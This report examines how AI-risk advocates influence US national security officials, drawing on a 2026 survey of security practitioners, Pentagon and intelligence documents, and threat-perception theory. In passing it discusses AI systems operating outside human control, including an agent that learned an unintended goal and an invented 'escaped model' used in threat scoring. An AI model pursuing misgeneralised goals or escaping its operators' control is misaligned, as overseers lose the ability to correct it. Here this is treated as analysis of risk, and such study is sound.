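# How arguments about AI risk influence national security officials

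## Advocates, officials and what counts as influence

Governments decide how quickly their armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt artificial intelligence, how they test it first, and whether to restrain the companies that build it. Researchers, campaigners and some company heads have tried to change those decisions by warning that AI could do harm on a very large scale. Many of the people they have to persuade work in defence, intelligence and security policy, where officials usually judge how dangerous a technology is by what a rival state could do with it.

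The two outlooks clashed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, then said that the United States must not lose the AI race. According to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava based on Politico's reporting, the Pentagon argued that a slower pace would let America's adversaries gain ground.

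The Pentagon had given much the same answer three years earlier. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to hold off on powerful AI until they could be confident of its effects. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that a pause would risk handing the lead to China or Russia, as C4ISRNet's *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) reported.

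In this report, an *advocate* is a person or body outside the security agencies that tries to change government policy on AI because of its risks. Amodei qualifies, although he also sells AI and has fought the Pentagon over the terms of its use. A *security official* is a civilian, military or intelligence official, or a legislator on a defence or intelligence committee, who helps decide national security policy. The *public case* is the argument about AI risk that advocates make to voters and the press. *Influence* is a change in an official's attention, beliefs, priorities or decisions that would not have happened without the advocate. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition is in showing that the change would not have happened anyway.

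### Who decides

Several offices in Washington make AI security policy. The list of addressees on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in the security agencies, is a fair guide to which ones. The fifteen officials on it include the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the CIA, and members of the president's staff such as the national security adviser and the science adviser.

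The Defense Department got the most work. Trump gave it 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. He also told it to work with the intelligence director and the National Security Agency (NSA) on standard methods for testing AI. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military networks. The president's science adviser reviews the testing methods before publication, and agency heads must report to him and to the national security adviser whenever they make an exception for a contractor that the policy would otherwise exclude.

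The list includes the Treasury but not the Commerce Department. Treasury's role extends beyond finance. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Commerce still matters because it controls exports of advanced chips. It also houses NIST, the standards agency through which the Biden administration ran voluntary testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Trump's memorandum brings testing into the security agencies, according to the former officials Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. An advocate with good contacts at Commerce and none at the NSA would have lost influence that June even if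 no official had changed their mind about AI.

Congress writes the annual defence bill, and its armed services and intelligence committees question the agencies. Much of what they hear comes from those agencies, and legislators weigh warnings about AI against the agencies' accounts of its military value. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026, for example, the Pentagon's AI chief credited two AI and data systems with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks (Stanley, 2026).

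These offices also disagree with each other, so "the Pentagon's view" is often just the view of whichever office spoke last. In July 2026 the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now. Senior NSA officials had argued that they would find it far harder to spot and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

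### What the warnings are about

*AI risk* means the chance that AI systems will cause serious harm. One kind is *misuse*, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do damage, for instance by breaking into a power company's network or designing a pathogen. Another is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Amodei says that cyberattack is a danger now, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come not long after. In an earlier essay he also raised political and economic dangers, which Quartz listed as autocracy, labour upheaval and a further concentration of wealth.

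Security officials also count falling behind a rival as a risk of AI, which many advocates would not. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate on US strategy in which one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk of all. An official who agrees that "the risks of AI are serious" may therefore have different risks in mind than an advocate does.

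The case for slowing down, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents it, is that making AI safe takes time, and developers who reach each new generation of systems before they know how to make it safe will eventually fail. Handing the safety work to AI systems speeds it up, but it still takes time. Most advocates who make this case do not want one country to stop alone. The researchers behind the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 asked for a coordinated slowdown, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

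### Attention, belief, priority, decision

Influence can stop at any of four stages. *Attention* means that an official takes a meeting, reads a briefing or asks a question about the subject at a hearing. *Belief* is a change in what the official thinks is true, for example that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. *Priority* is how high the official ranks the danger among other demands on money and time. A *decision* is an order, a budget line, a contract term or a vote.

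A meeting is evidence only of attention. Officials meet people for many reasons, including courtesy, curiosity and wanting to know what the other side will say next. A sympathetic quotation shows a little more. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the weaponisation of AI models concerning in June 2026. We can probably infer something about his beliefs from that remark, but not what he would give up to reduce the danger, and he placed the responsibility on the companies.

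An official can believe that an AI risk is real without making it a priority. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) in which he told his commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hegseth did not deny that it might fail, but he treated delay as the greater risk and ordered that the newest models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. An advocate who brought him proof that alignment is imperfect would be telling him something he had already acknowledged in the strategy.

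The stages need not come in order either. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* sets out three routes for advocates, and only the first depends on changing what officials believe. Advocates can try to raise officials' concern with better arguments, which assumes that officials would care more if they knew more. Whittlestone calls this assumption reasonable but says it has limits. They can also accept the current level of concern and propose measures that serve another government goal as well, or draft policies now and wait for an incident. An advocate who takes the second route may win a decision from an official who never shares their concern.

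In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they care about, which supports the case for waiting. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Barack Obama was pulling out of the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back.

Decisions do not always last. In October 2024, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented a memorandum that he called the nation's first strategy for harnessing AI's power and managing its risks (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). A memorandum from President Trump rescinded it about nineteen months later. How much of its substance was lost is disputed. Horowitz, who worked on these questions at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity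 than change in the new text.

### How researchers look for influence

Political scientists have struggled for decades to decide what counts as influence. In *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, Vannoni (2026) counts tens of definitions of interest-group influence and about as many ways to measure it. Three methods matter most for AI policy.

The cleanest method is the *experiment*, in which a researcher randomly assigns officials different versions of a briefing and compares their answers afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers must come from the text or from luck, which a large enough sample makes unlikely. Experiments work well for studying attention and belief, but they are close to useless for major decisions, because researchers can't run a randomised trial on a presidential memorandum.

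*Process tracing* means following one decision step by step, through its documents and participants, to see what an interest group wanted, whom it approached, how those people responded, and whether the result matched what the group wanted. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) cites a study of a business group, the European Round Table of Industrialists, whose author argued that the group had helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. The evidence was that the group had access to the key people, its ideas appeared in the decisions, and the timing fitted.

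Gaps in the record are the method's weak point. Dür warns that when lobbying happens in private, a researcher may find no evidence of influence and wrongly conclude that there was none. This problem is worse in security policy than almost anywhere else. Part of Trump's memorandum, for example, is a classified annex. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but lobbyists like to claim successes and officials like to say that nobody sways them. The amount of lobbying does not show how much influence a group has, either. A group may campaign loudly to please its members, or say little because officials anticipated its objections and gave way in advance.

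The third method, *preference attainment*, compares what a group asked for with what the government adopted. Vannoni reports that researchers have recently converged on it, and it is appealing because requests and laws are both written down. But a match does not show that the group influenced the government, which might have made the same decision anyway. When Trump signed his memorandum, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco singled out the updated military AI policies and the expansion of technical talent. Even if the group had asked for exactly those things, the match would not prove influence, because Horowitz notes that people already expected one of the updates, the revision of the autonomous weapons directive.

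It is also a mistake to assume that a group that lost had no influence. Its opponents were lobbying too, and it may have prevented a worse outcome. Surveys that ask who has influence do not solve this problem, because they measure reputation. Dür found that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

Dür recommends combining methods, which suits this subject. A match between what advocates requested and what officials did is persuasive when there is also evidence that the officials had leaned the other way, and when no incident, court case or rival lobby explains the change equally well. Few claims about the influence of AI advocacy have that much support.

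### Three kinds of disagreement

Advocates and officials can disagree about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how far behind China is. Trump holds that the fears are unfounded because advanced AI will stay under human control. This is a factual claim that evidence could in principle settle.

Advocates and officials can disagree about what matters most. Two people may accept the same forecasts and still differ on how bad it would be for a rival state to hold a decisive lead, and more data on model behaviour will not resolve that disagreement.

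They can also disagree about *what a remedy would achieve*. In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The officer did not say whether AI is dangerous, and was objecting to a slowdown by one side, which the July petitioners had not asked for. The officer may have missed the distinction, or may have thought that a coordinated slowdown would become unilateral as soon as China cheated.

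An invented example shows how much hangs on this last kind. Slowing down pays only if

(fall in the chance of AI catastrophe × its cost) > (rise in the chance of a rival's decisive lead × its cost).

Let an advocate and an official both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and let both call it ten times as bad as a rival's lead. The advocate thinks that slowing down would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and raise the rival's chance of a decisive lead by 5. The official thinks that it would cut catastrophe by 0.5 points and raise the rival's chance by 20. If a rival's lead costs 1 unit, the sums are these:

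| | Gain from slowing | Loss from slowing | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | Slow down |
| Official | 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | Race |

The table omits the official's 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe because only the change in that chance affects the decision. Persuading the official that the risk is real therefore changes nothing, since the official already believes it. A larger risk would leave more to cut, but the official thinks that slowing removes only a twentieth of the danger (0.5 points out of 10). If that share stayed fixed, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 40% before slowing became the better choice.

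An appeal to values would not do much either. To agree with the advocate, the official would have to regard catastrophe as more than 40 times as bad as a rival's lead, while the advocate needs a ratio of only 1.25. If the official were persuaded to lower the estimate for the rival to the advocate's 5 points, the gain and loss would be exactly equal. But if the official accepts the advocate's 4-point cut in the risk of catastrophe and keeps every other number, the gain is 0.40 and the loss is 0.20, which reverses the official's conclusion.

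The official could give 0.5 without being complacent. Someone who expects China to carry on regardless will think that an American slowdown mostly changes where the dangerous system gets built. If China verifiably joined the slowdown, the first number would rise and the second would fall, which is why so much of the argument is about whether a slowdown would be unilateral.

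## What security officials say about AI risk

The official in that example believes that AI could cause a catastrophe and still prefers to race. There was little public evidence on how many real officials think this way until September 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published a survey of people who work or have worked on national security policy. The report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), gives 111 respondents' answers to more than 70 questions.

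IST invited 350 people and collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Of those who finished, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the president's own offices and 21% in an intelligence agency. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which advised on the questions, saying her institute had found such people very hard to reach.

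### Which dangers come first

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by an adversary, such as an AI-enabled biological or cyber weapon, made the top three for 72% of them. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security holes in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%.

The last of these is the closest to what advocates mean by loss of control, but advocates often describe a system that resists its operators. Several respondents instead described operators who hand over one task after another until nobody can take the work back. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about losing backups and human skills along the way.

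Respondents ranked concerns about control higher on a separate question about AI in the armed forces. Their top concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can keep up with, which 62% put in their top three. Lethal systems that act without human authorisation had the second-highest average rank, and rivals' AI eroding America's technological lead came third. Respondents therefore worry about more than China, since two of their top three military concerns are about American commanders losing control of machines. The two questions offered different options, so we shouldn't compare the percentages too closely.

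### A one-in-three chance of losing control

IST also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so the median represents the typical respondent poorly. Part of the worry comes from short timelines, as the median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032.

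The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreported this result in its publicity. Its press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gave the median probability of 33% as the share of respondents who expected the scenario to happen. Mauro records Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median probability of 33% does not support that.

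Respondents were much less worried about mass death. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or higher to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. The typical respondent, then, thinks that AI could well slip out of human control but that this probably won't kill millions of people. An advocate who hears "33%" and assumes that the official expects the same outcome they do will misunderstand the official's concern.

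The project is partly named after Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted a similar estimate for AI. It asked respondents how likely they thought an AI-caused catastrophe was, and how high a risk of one society should tolerate for the wealth and strategic advantage of leading in AI. The result that got the most attention was that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit.

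Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner refer to "a majority of respondents", but this is true only of the half who gave concrete answers to both. Nine of the 34 chose the same probability range for both questions, so they might be slightly over or slightly under their limit. Of those who answered the question about limits, 24% said they were too uncertain to set one.

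People's risk estimates can also exceed their limits even when they think catastrophe is unlikely. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a risk below 1%, so someone in that group who estimates the risk at 2% counts towards the 61%.

More importantly, the question is about how the risk of AI compares with the benefits of leading in it, not about whether slowing down would reduce that risk. The official in the invented example could be well over the limit and still vote to race. The 61% is good evidence of discomfort, but we can infer little from it about what these people would support.

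### Speed, safety and what gets in the way

IST asked directly about the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development. The most common answer was "balanced", at 38%. Another 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, a difference of three or four people. More respondents wanted to strongly prioritise safety (12%) than speed (2%).

Respondents were also asked what kind of AI to build, with a choice between high and low autonomy and between general and narrow purposes. Only 10% wanted to prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, the kind the leading AI companies are trying to build.

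Roughly three quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluating models as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, and nearly as many said the same of technical safeguards. International coordination came last, at 44%. The July petitioners asked for a coordinated slowdown, which depends on the measure that respondents trust least. The low rating may reflect doubt that coordination is feasible rather than opposition to it, since 61% also said that the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

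Respondents mostly named institutional problems as the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Speed of response was the most common answer (59%), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%).

In their written answers, respondents said that senior officials lack technical expertise and so rely on AI companies to tell them what the companies' products can do. The government can't check what it is told because it has too little capacity to test the models itself. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026), a trade-press report on the survey, made this gap its headline. Respondents also knew of no threshold or procedure that would lead to a decision if a warning sign of losing control did appear. Asked whether reliable warning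 signs would come before human-level AI, 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical.

Some respondents who complained about slow government wanted faster safeguards. Others, writing about the armed forces, wanted faster adoption of AI, and one blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control". Both groups would agree with an advocate that the government moves too slowly, but the second group would want to remove the reviews that the advocate hopes to strengthen.

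These 111 officials mostly believe the public case, though many advocates assume that officials don't. They take loss of control seriously, rank misuse above it, and doubt that their institutions could act on either. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not help them much. An independent testing office or a written procedure for what to do when a model misbehaves might be more useful.

But almost all the respondents also said that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is moving. If they are right, their colleagues outside the survey's sample do not share their views and have yet to be persuaded.

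### How far to trust the survey

The survey's main weakness is its sample. IST recruited through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and paid $150 for a completed survey. Of those who took part, 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of AI specialists in the security world. Officials who rarely deal with AI, such as a general who runs supply depots or a member of Congress focused on other issues, were unlikely to be included.

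The 32% response rate adds to the uncertainty. IST found that 87% of respondents put the chance of losing control at 10% or higher. If all 239 people who did not finish the survey would have put it below 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. That extreme case is implausible, but it shows how much the missing answers could matter.

The study was funded by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that hosts a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Its head of AI and national security called the results a "wake up call for policymakers" in IST's press release. There is no sign that the funder skewed the questions, which IST developed with help from outside specialists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also print answers that don't support the funder's position, including several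 from people who reject human-level AI as a useful concept for policy. But the errors in the publicity all made respondents sound more alarmed than they were.

Other problems are smaller. The 87% combines serving officials with former ones, who can speak freely but no longer make official decisions. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the first one. When IST asked for low, middle and high estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, 17 people gave dates that were out of order even after the researchers had corrected the obvious mix-ups. Those people may know a great deal about security, but they aren't practised forecasters, and their probabilities are best read as rough estimates.

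IST began collecting answers shortly after Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model and stopped just before the incidents of July and August 2026, in which AI systems broke into real computer networks. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results. The results may therefore understate how worried officials are now, even though the sample probably overstates how worried they were in the spring. We can't tell which effect is larger.

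The ranking of threats is probably the most reliable finding. IST recruited people with an unusual interest in AI risk through a network that studies it, and even they ranked misuse far above ceding agency to machines. The gap is probably wider among officials who think less about AI.

All the respondents were based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn against applying the answers to other countries. They knew of no earlier public data of this kind on the national security community, so the views of British and Chinese officials remain largely guesswork. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but this shows only what Beijing was willing to endorse. It is weaker evidence of Chinese officials' views than anonymous answers from Chinese generals would be. This gap matters because an American official's opinion of a coordinated slowdown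 depends heavily on whether people in Beijing are also worried about AI.

### What the government has put in writing

The priorities in official documents are different. In the Department of War strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ranked the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment, under the heading "Speed Wins". The rest of the memorandum puts this ranking into practice. Hegseth ordered the department to measure how fast AI projects reach the forces, with monthly reports to his deputy. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also told the department to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts so that suppliers could not add their own limits.

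The sharpest contrast with the survey is over testing. Respondents considered it the most effective protection against catastrophe, while Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which his staff must remove whatever slows down fielding. He may have meant only that tests should be quicker, but a programme manager whose monthly report measures speed of deployment has an obvious reason to read the instruction more broadly. Official policy on testing isn't uniform, since Trump told the Pentagon five months later to help develop standard tests.

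The intelligence agencies sound more cautious. In the March 2026 edition of the annual threat assessment that Congress requires, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". It added that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before agencies deploy them widely. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), who presented the assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, went further. Her written statement came close to the public case, referring to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

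These sentences are easy to overinterpret. The agencies attached no programme or deadline to them, and the next paragraph of the assessment is about the advantages of leading the world in AI. Most of the roughly one-page AI section deals with chips, military uses and China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030. The top concerns listed for the American homeland are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI isn't among them, though it could make several of them worse.

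Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) nonetheless finds that US intelligence agencies treated AI far more prominently than in 2024 or 2025, mostly as something that shapes other threats. The article also points out that the agencies made no meaningful mention of AI-generated disinformation, which IST's respondents ranked second. Senior officials had discussed it at length at the corresponding hearing in 2024.

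### AI experts see the race as a danger

Security officials' views can be compared with those of people who study AI for a living. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 international experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. The two projects aren't fully independent, because Tkeshelashvili also co-wrote the Delphi study with many others.

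The headline numbers look far more alarming than IST's, but they measure something different.

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 111 US security practitioners | 272 international AI experts |
| Meaning of catastrophe | More than 10 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable social damage |
| Period | Before 2050 | 2025 to 2030 |
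| Result | 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more | Average estimate of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so the experts' lower threshold explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because they were also considering a much shorter period.

The officials and the AI experts both put deliberate misuse first when asked for their top three concerns, and both put disinformation near the top. Weapons and cyberattacks led among the experts with 26.8%. That is lower than the officials' 72%, partly because the experts spread their choices over 24 options. The experts also named national security as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks.

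The sources differ most clearly over competition. The AI experts rated "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result, among the most severe risks, level with weapons and dangerous capabilities. They estimated about a 17% chance that such racing would cause a catastrophe within five years, and thought practical, affordable precautions could cut it to 7%. In the official documents, competition is mainly a reason to hurry. IST's respondents fall in between. They listed the loss of America's technological lead among their main military concerns, but 54% also expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

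This suggests that advocates and security officials agree more about the dangers of AI than their public arguments imply. Neither study examined the harder question of whether an American decision to slow down would ease the race or simply cause the United States to lose it.

### Why private views and official documents differ

Some of the gap between the survey and the documents is only apparent. The intelligence agencies focus mainly on threats in the coming year, while IST asked about the next ten. A 33% chance over ten years works out at about 4% a year if the risk is spread evenly:

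1 − (1 − 0.33)^(1/10) ≈ 0.04.

The figure for 2026 would be even lower for someone who expects human-level AI in 2032. An analyst could hold the survey's median view and, without contradiction, leave loss of control off a list of this year's main threats.

The documents also have different authors. Hegseth is a political appointee carrying out the president's policy, while many of IST's respondents served under earlier administrations. Officials like Hegseth and Gabbard write on behalf of institutions that answer to the president. Gabbard told the Senate that the threat assessment followed the structure of priorities in Trump's National Security Strategy. The next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she told the House intelligence committee that her briefing did not represent her "personal views or opinions".

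Disinformation shows how politics can affect what such a document includes. Fake content made with AI persisted between 2024 and 2026, but Republicans and the Trump administration spent those years dismantling the government's efforts against misinformation, as Defense One recounts, and the subject then disappeared from the assessment. The analysts may have honestly changed their minds, but a simpler explanation is that they knew what their superiors wanted to read. If a threat that half of IST's specialists put in their top three can drop out this way, the absence of another threat from an official list is weak evidence that officials don't believe in it.

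The public record is also incomplete. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and the intelligence agencies give policymakers more detail in private. Concerns about specific American systems would be more likely to appear there than in a public document, which Beijing can read.

Officials risk nothing by expressing worry in an anonymous survey. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 93% of the 42 people who answered the optional section on cybersecurity wanted some kind of regulatory standard, but the Institute notes that this support has not led to many public calls for regulation. A serving official who publicly called for it would be contradicting the administration's policy, and a former one might be putting consulting work at risk. We can't tell from the survey how many respondents would speak publicly despite these risks.

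Hegseth's memorandum is a better guide than the survey to what the Pentagon will do next month, because people's budgets and careers depend on following it. The survey is more useful for finding out who inside the system might already agree with an advocate, and what they would need before they could act.

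## How security institutions judge a threat

Before adding a danger to an official list of threats, government officials have to notice it, identify who is behind it, estimate what those people can do and what they want, and compare it with the other threats on the list. Advocates mostly present evidence about what AI systems can do. Security officials also ask who would use those systems against the country, and some AI risks don't involve anyone doing so.

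### Capability times intent

A common rule of thumb in defence circles goes back to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, quotes it as

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Threat is estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by putting weapons in the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Soviet threat ended instead because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

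Here are three AI dangers with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Danger | Capability | Intent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state uses AI to attack power grids | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| A company's model escapes its operators' control | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Terrorists already want to kill people but lack the skill. If a laboratory test shows that a model would raise their capability from 0.2 to 0.4, the threat doubles, so an advocate can give an analyst a result to use straight away. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon expects this sort of danger to matter more than war between great powers. He argues that even very advanced AI would leave nuclear states able to destroy each other but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach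 of small groups.

The escaped model scores zero however capable it is. An analyst might reply that a system with goals of its own has something like intent. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington defence think tank, describes an AI agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept going right. It had learned the wrong goal in training, without any adversary or ill will. Even if the analyst gave such a system 0.1 for intent, the threat would be 0.08, still the lowest of the three.

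Singer's formula also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. Greenhough compares it with the standard risk calculation, probability times impact, which can rank threats in the opposite order. Suppose the grid attack has a 40% chance and an impact of 10, while the escape has a 2% chance and an impact of 1,000. The attack then scores 4 and the escape 20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) examines AI in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which makes it easier to include dangers that don't come from an enemy. Advocates could also describe the escaped model as an enemy, the kind of move that scholars of securitisation study.

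Security officials can treat even a modest gain in capability as a top priority when the intent behind it is hostile. Stigler (2016), of the US Naval War College, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". Kennedy ran that risk over missiles that, in Stigler's view, would have made the United States only slightly more vulnerable.

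We shouldn't take the formula too literally, because few officials calculate a number with it. Greenhough, who has worked as a defence analyst, says it is still in use, but this is one analyst's account. The formula does fit the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, in which misuse by an adversary came first.

### Why a rival's caution looks suspicious

Intent is usually the harder part of a threat to estimate. According to *Deterrence and Perception*, it is generally easier to judge what would count as harm than whether someone will carry out a threat.

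The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained many of the mistakes officials make in judging threats in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. People fit new information to what they already believe, and they tend to see another government's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. An official who thinks that Beijing is bent on dominance may therefore see a Chinese start-up's free model as a move by the state, though the company may just be trying to attract customers.

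Two years later, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Its leaders know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too, so when the rival arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson seems not to have considered that Moscow might fear the treaty even if it planned no attack.

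Restraint is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Beijing told its AI companies to slow down, a suspicious American official could take this as a trick or as a sign of weakness, perhaps caused by a shortage of chips. Jervis notes that when a great power retreats, others see weakness and an invitation to attack. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, argues that hawkish officials tend to see reassuring acts as attempts to deceive, or as the product of economic or domestic needs. Either interpretation is a reason to keep racing, because the United States could beat a weak rival and would have to stay ahead of a dishonest one. American officials can also expect Beijing to interpret an American slowdown in the same two ways.

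Even an official who would like both countries to slow down may refuse to go first. Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters eat best if they all work together but any of them can run off after a rabbit. Give the outcomes these invented values for the United States: 4 if both countries slow down, 3 if only China does, 2 if both race, and 1 if only the United States slows down. Let *p* be the chance that China slows down too. Slowing is the better choice if

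4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 50%. Now suppose the official thinks that slowing down alone would be ruinous and gives it −10 instead of 1. The official must then be more than 92% sure of China. Nothing else has changed, and a joint slowdown is still the official's favourite outcome. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited in this way the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

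He suggests using inspections and dividing deals into small steps so that one betrayal does little harm. Inspection is difficult with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

Some officials never consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. Similarly, an official who responds to a call to slow down AI development by calling it "unilateral disarmament" leaves out the possibility that both sides slow down.

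Suspicion is sometimes right, though. Jervis gives the counterexample of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders understood the security dilemma well and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Leaders trust meetings, agencies count weapons

Yarhi-Milo studied how the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the Reagan administration in its second term judged Soviet intentions, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. She wanted to know whether officials rely mainly on an adversary's weapons, on high-stakes actions such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, or on whatever signals they personally find convincing. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She checked whether officials' judgments changed when the adversary's weapons or actions did, and whether officials gave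 those changes as their reasons.

Leaders often disagreed about the same event. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter concluded that Moscow was expansionist. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, had reached that view during 1978, but Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, never did. Carter's reaction was partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier, thought they understood each other, and found Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion insulting.

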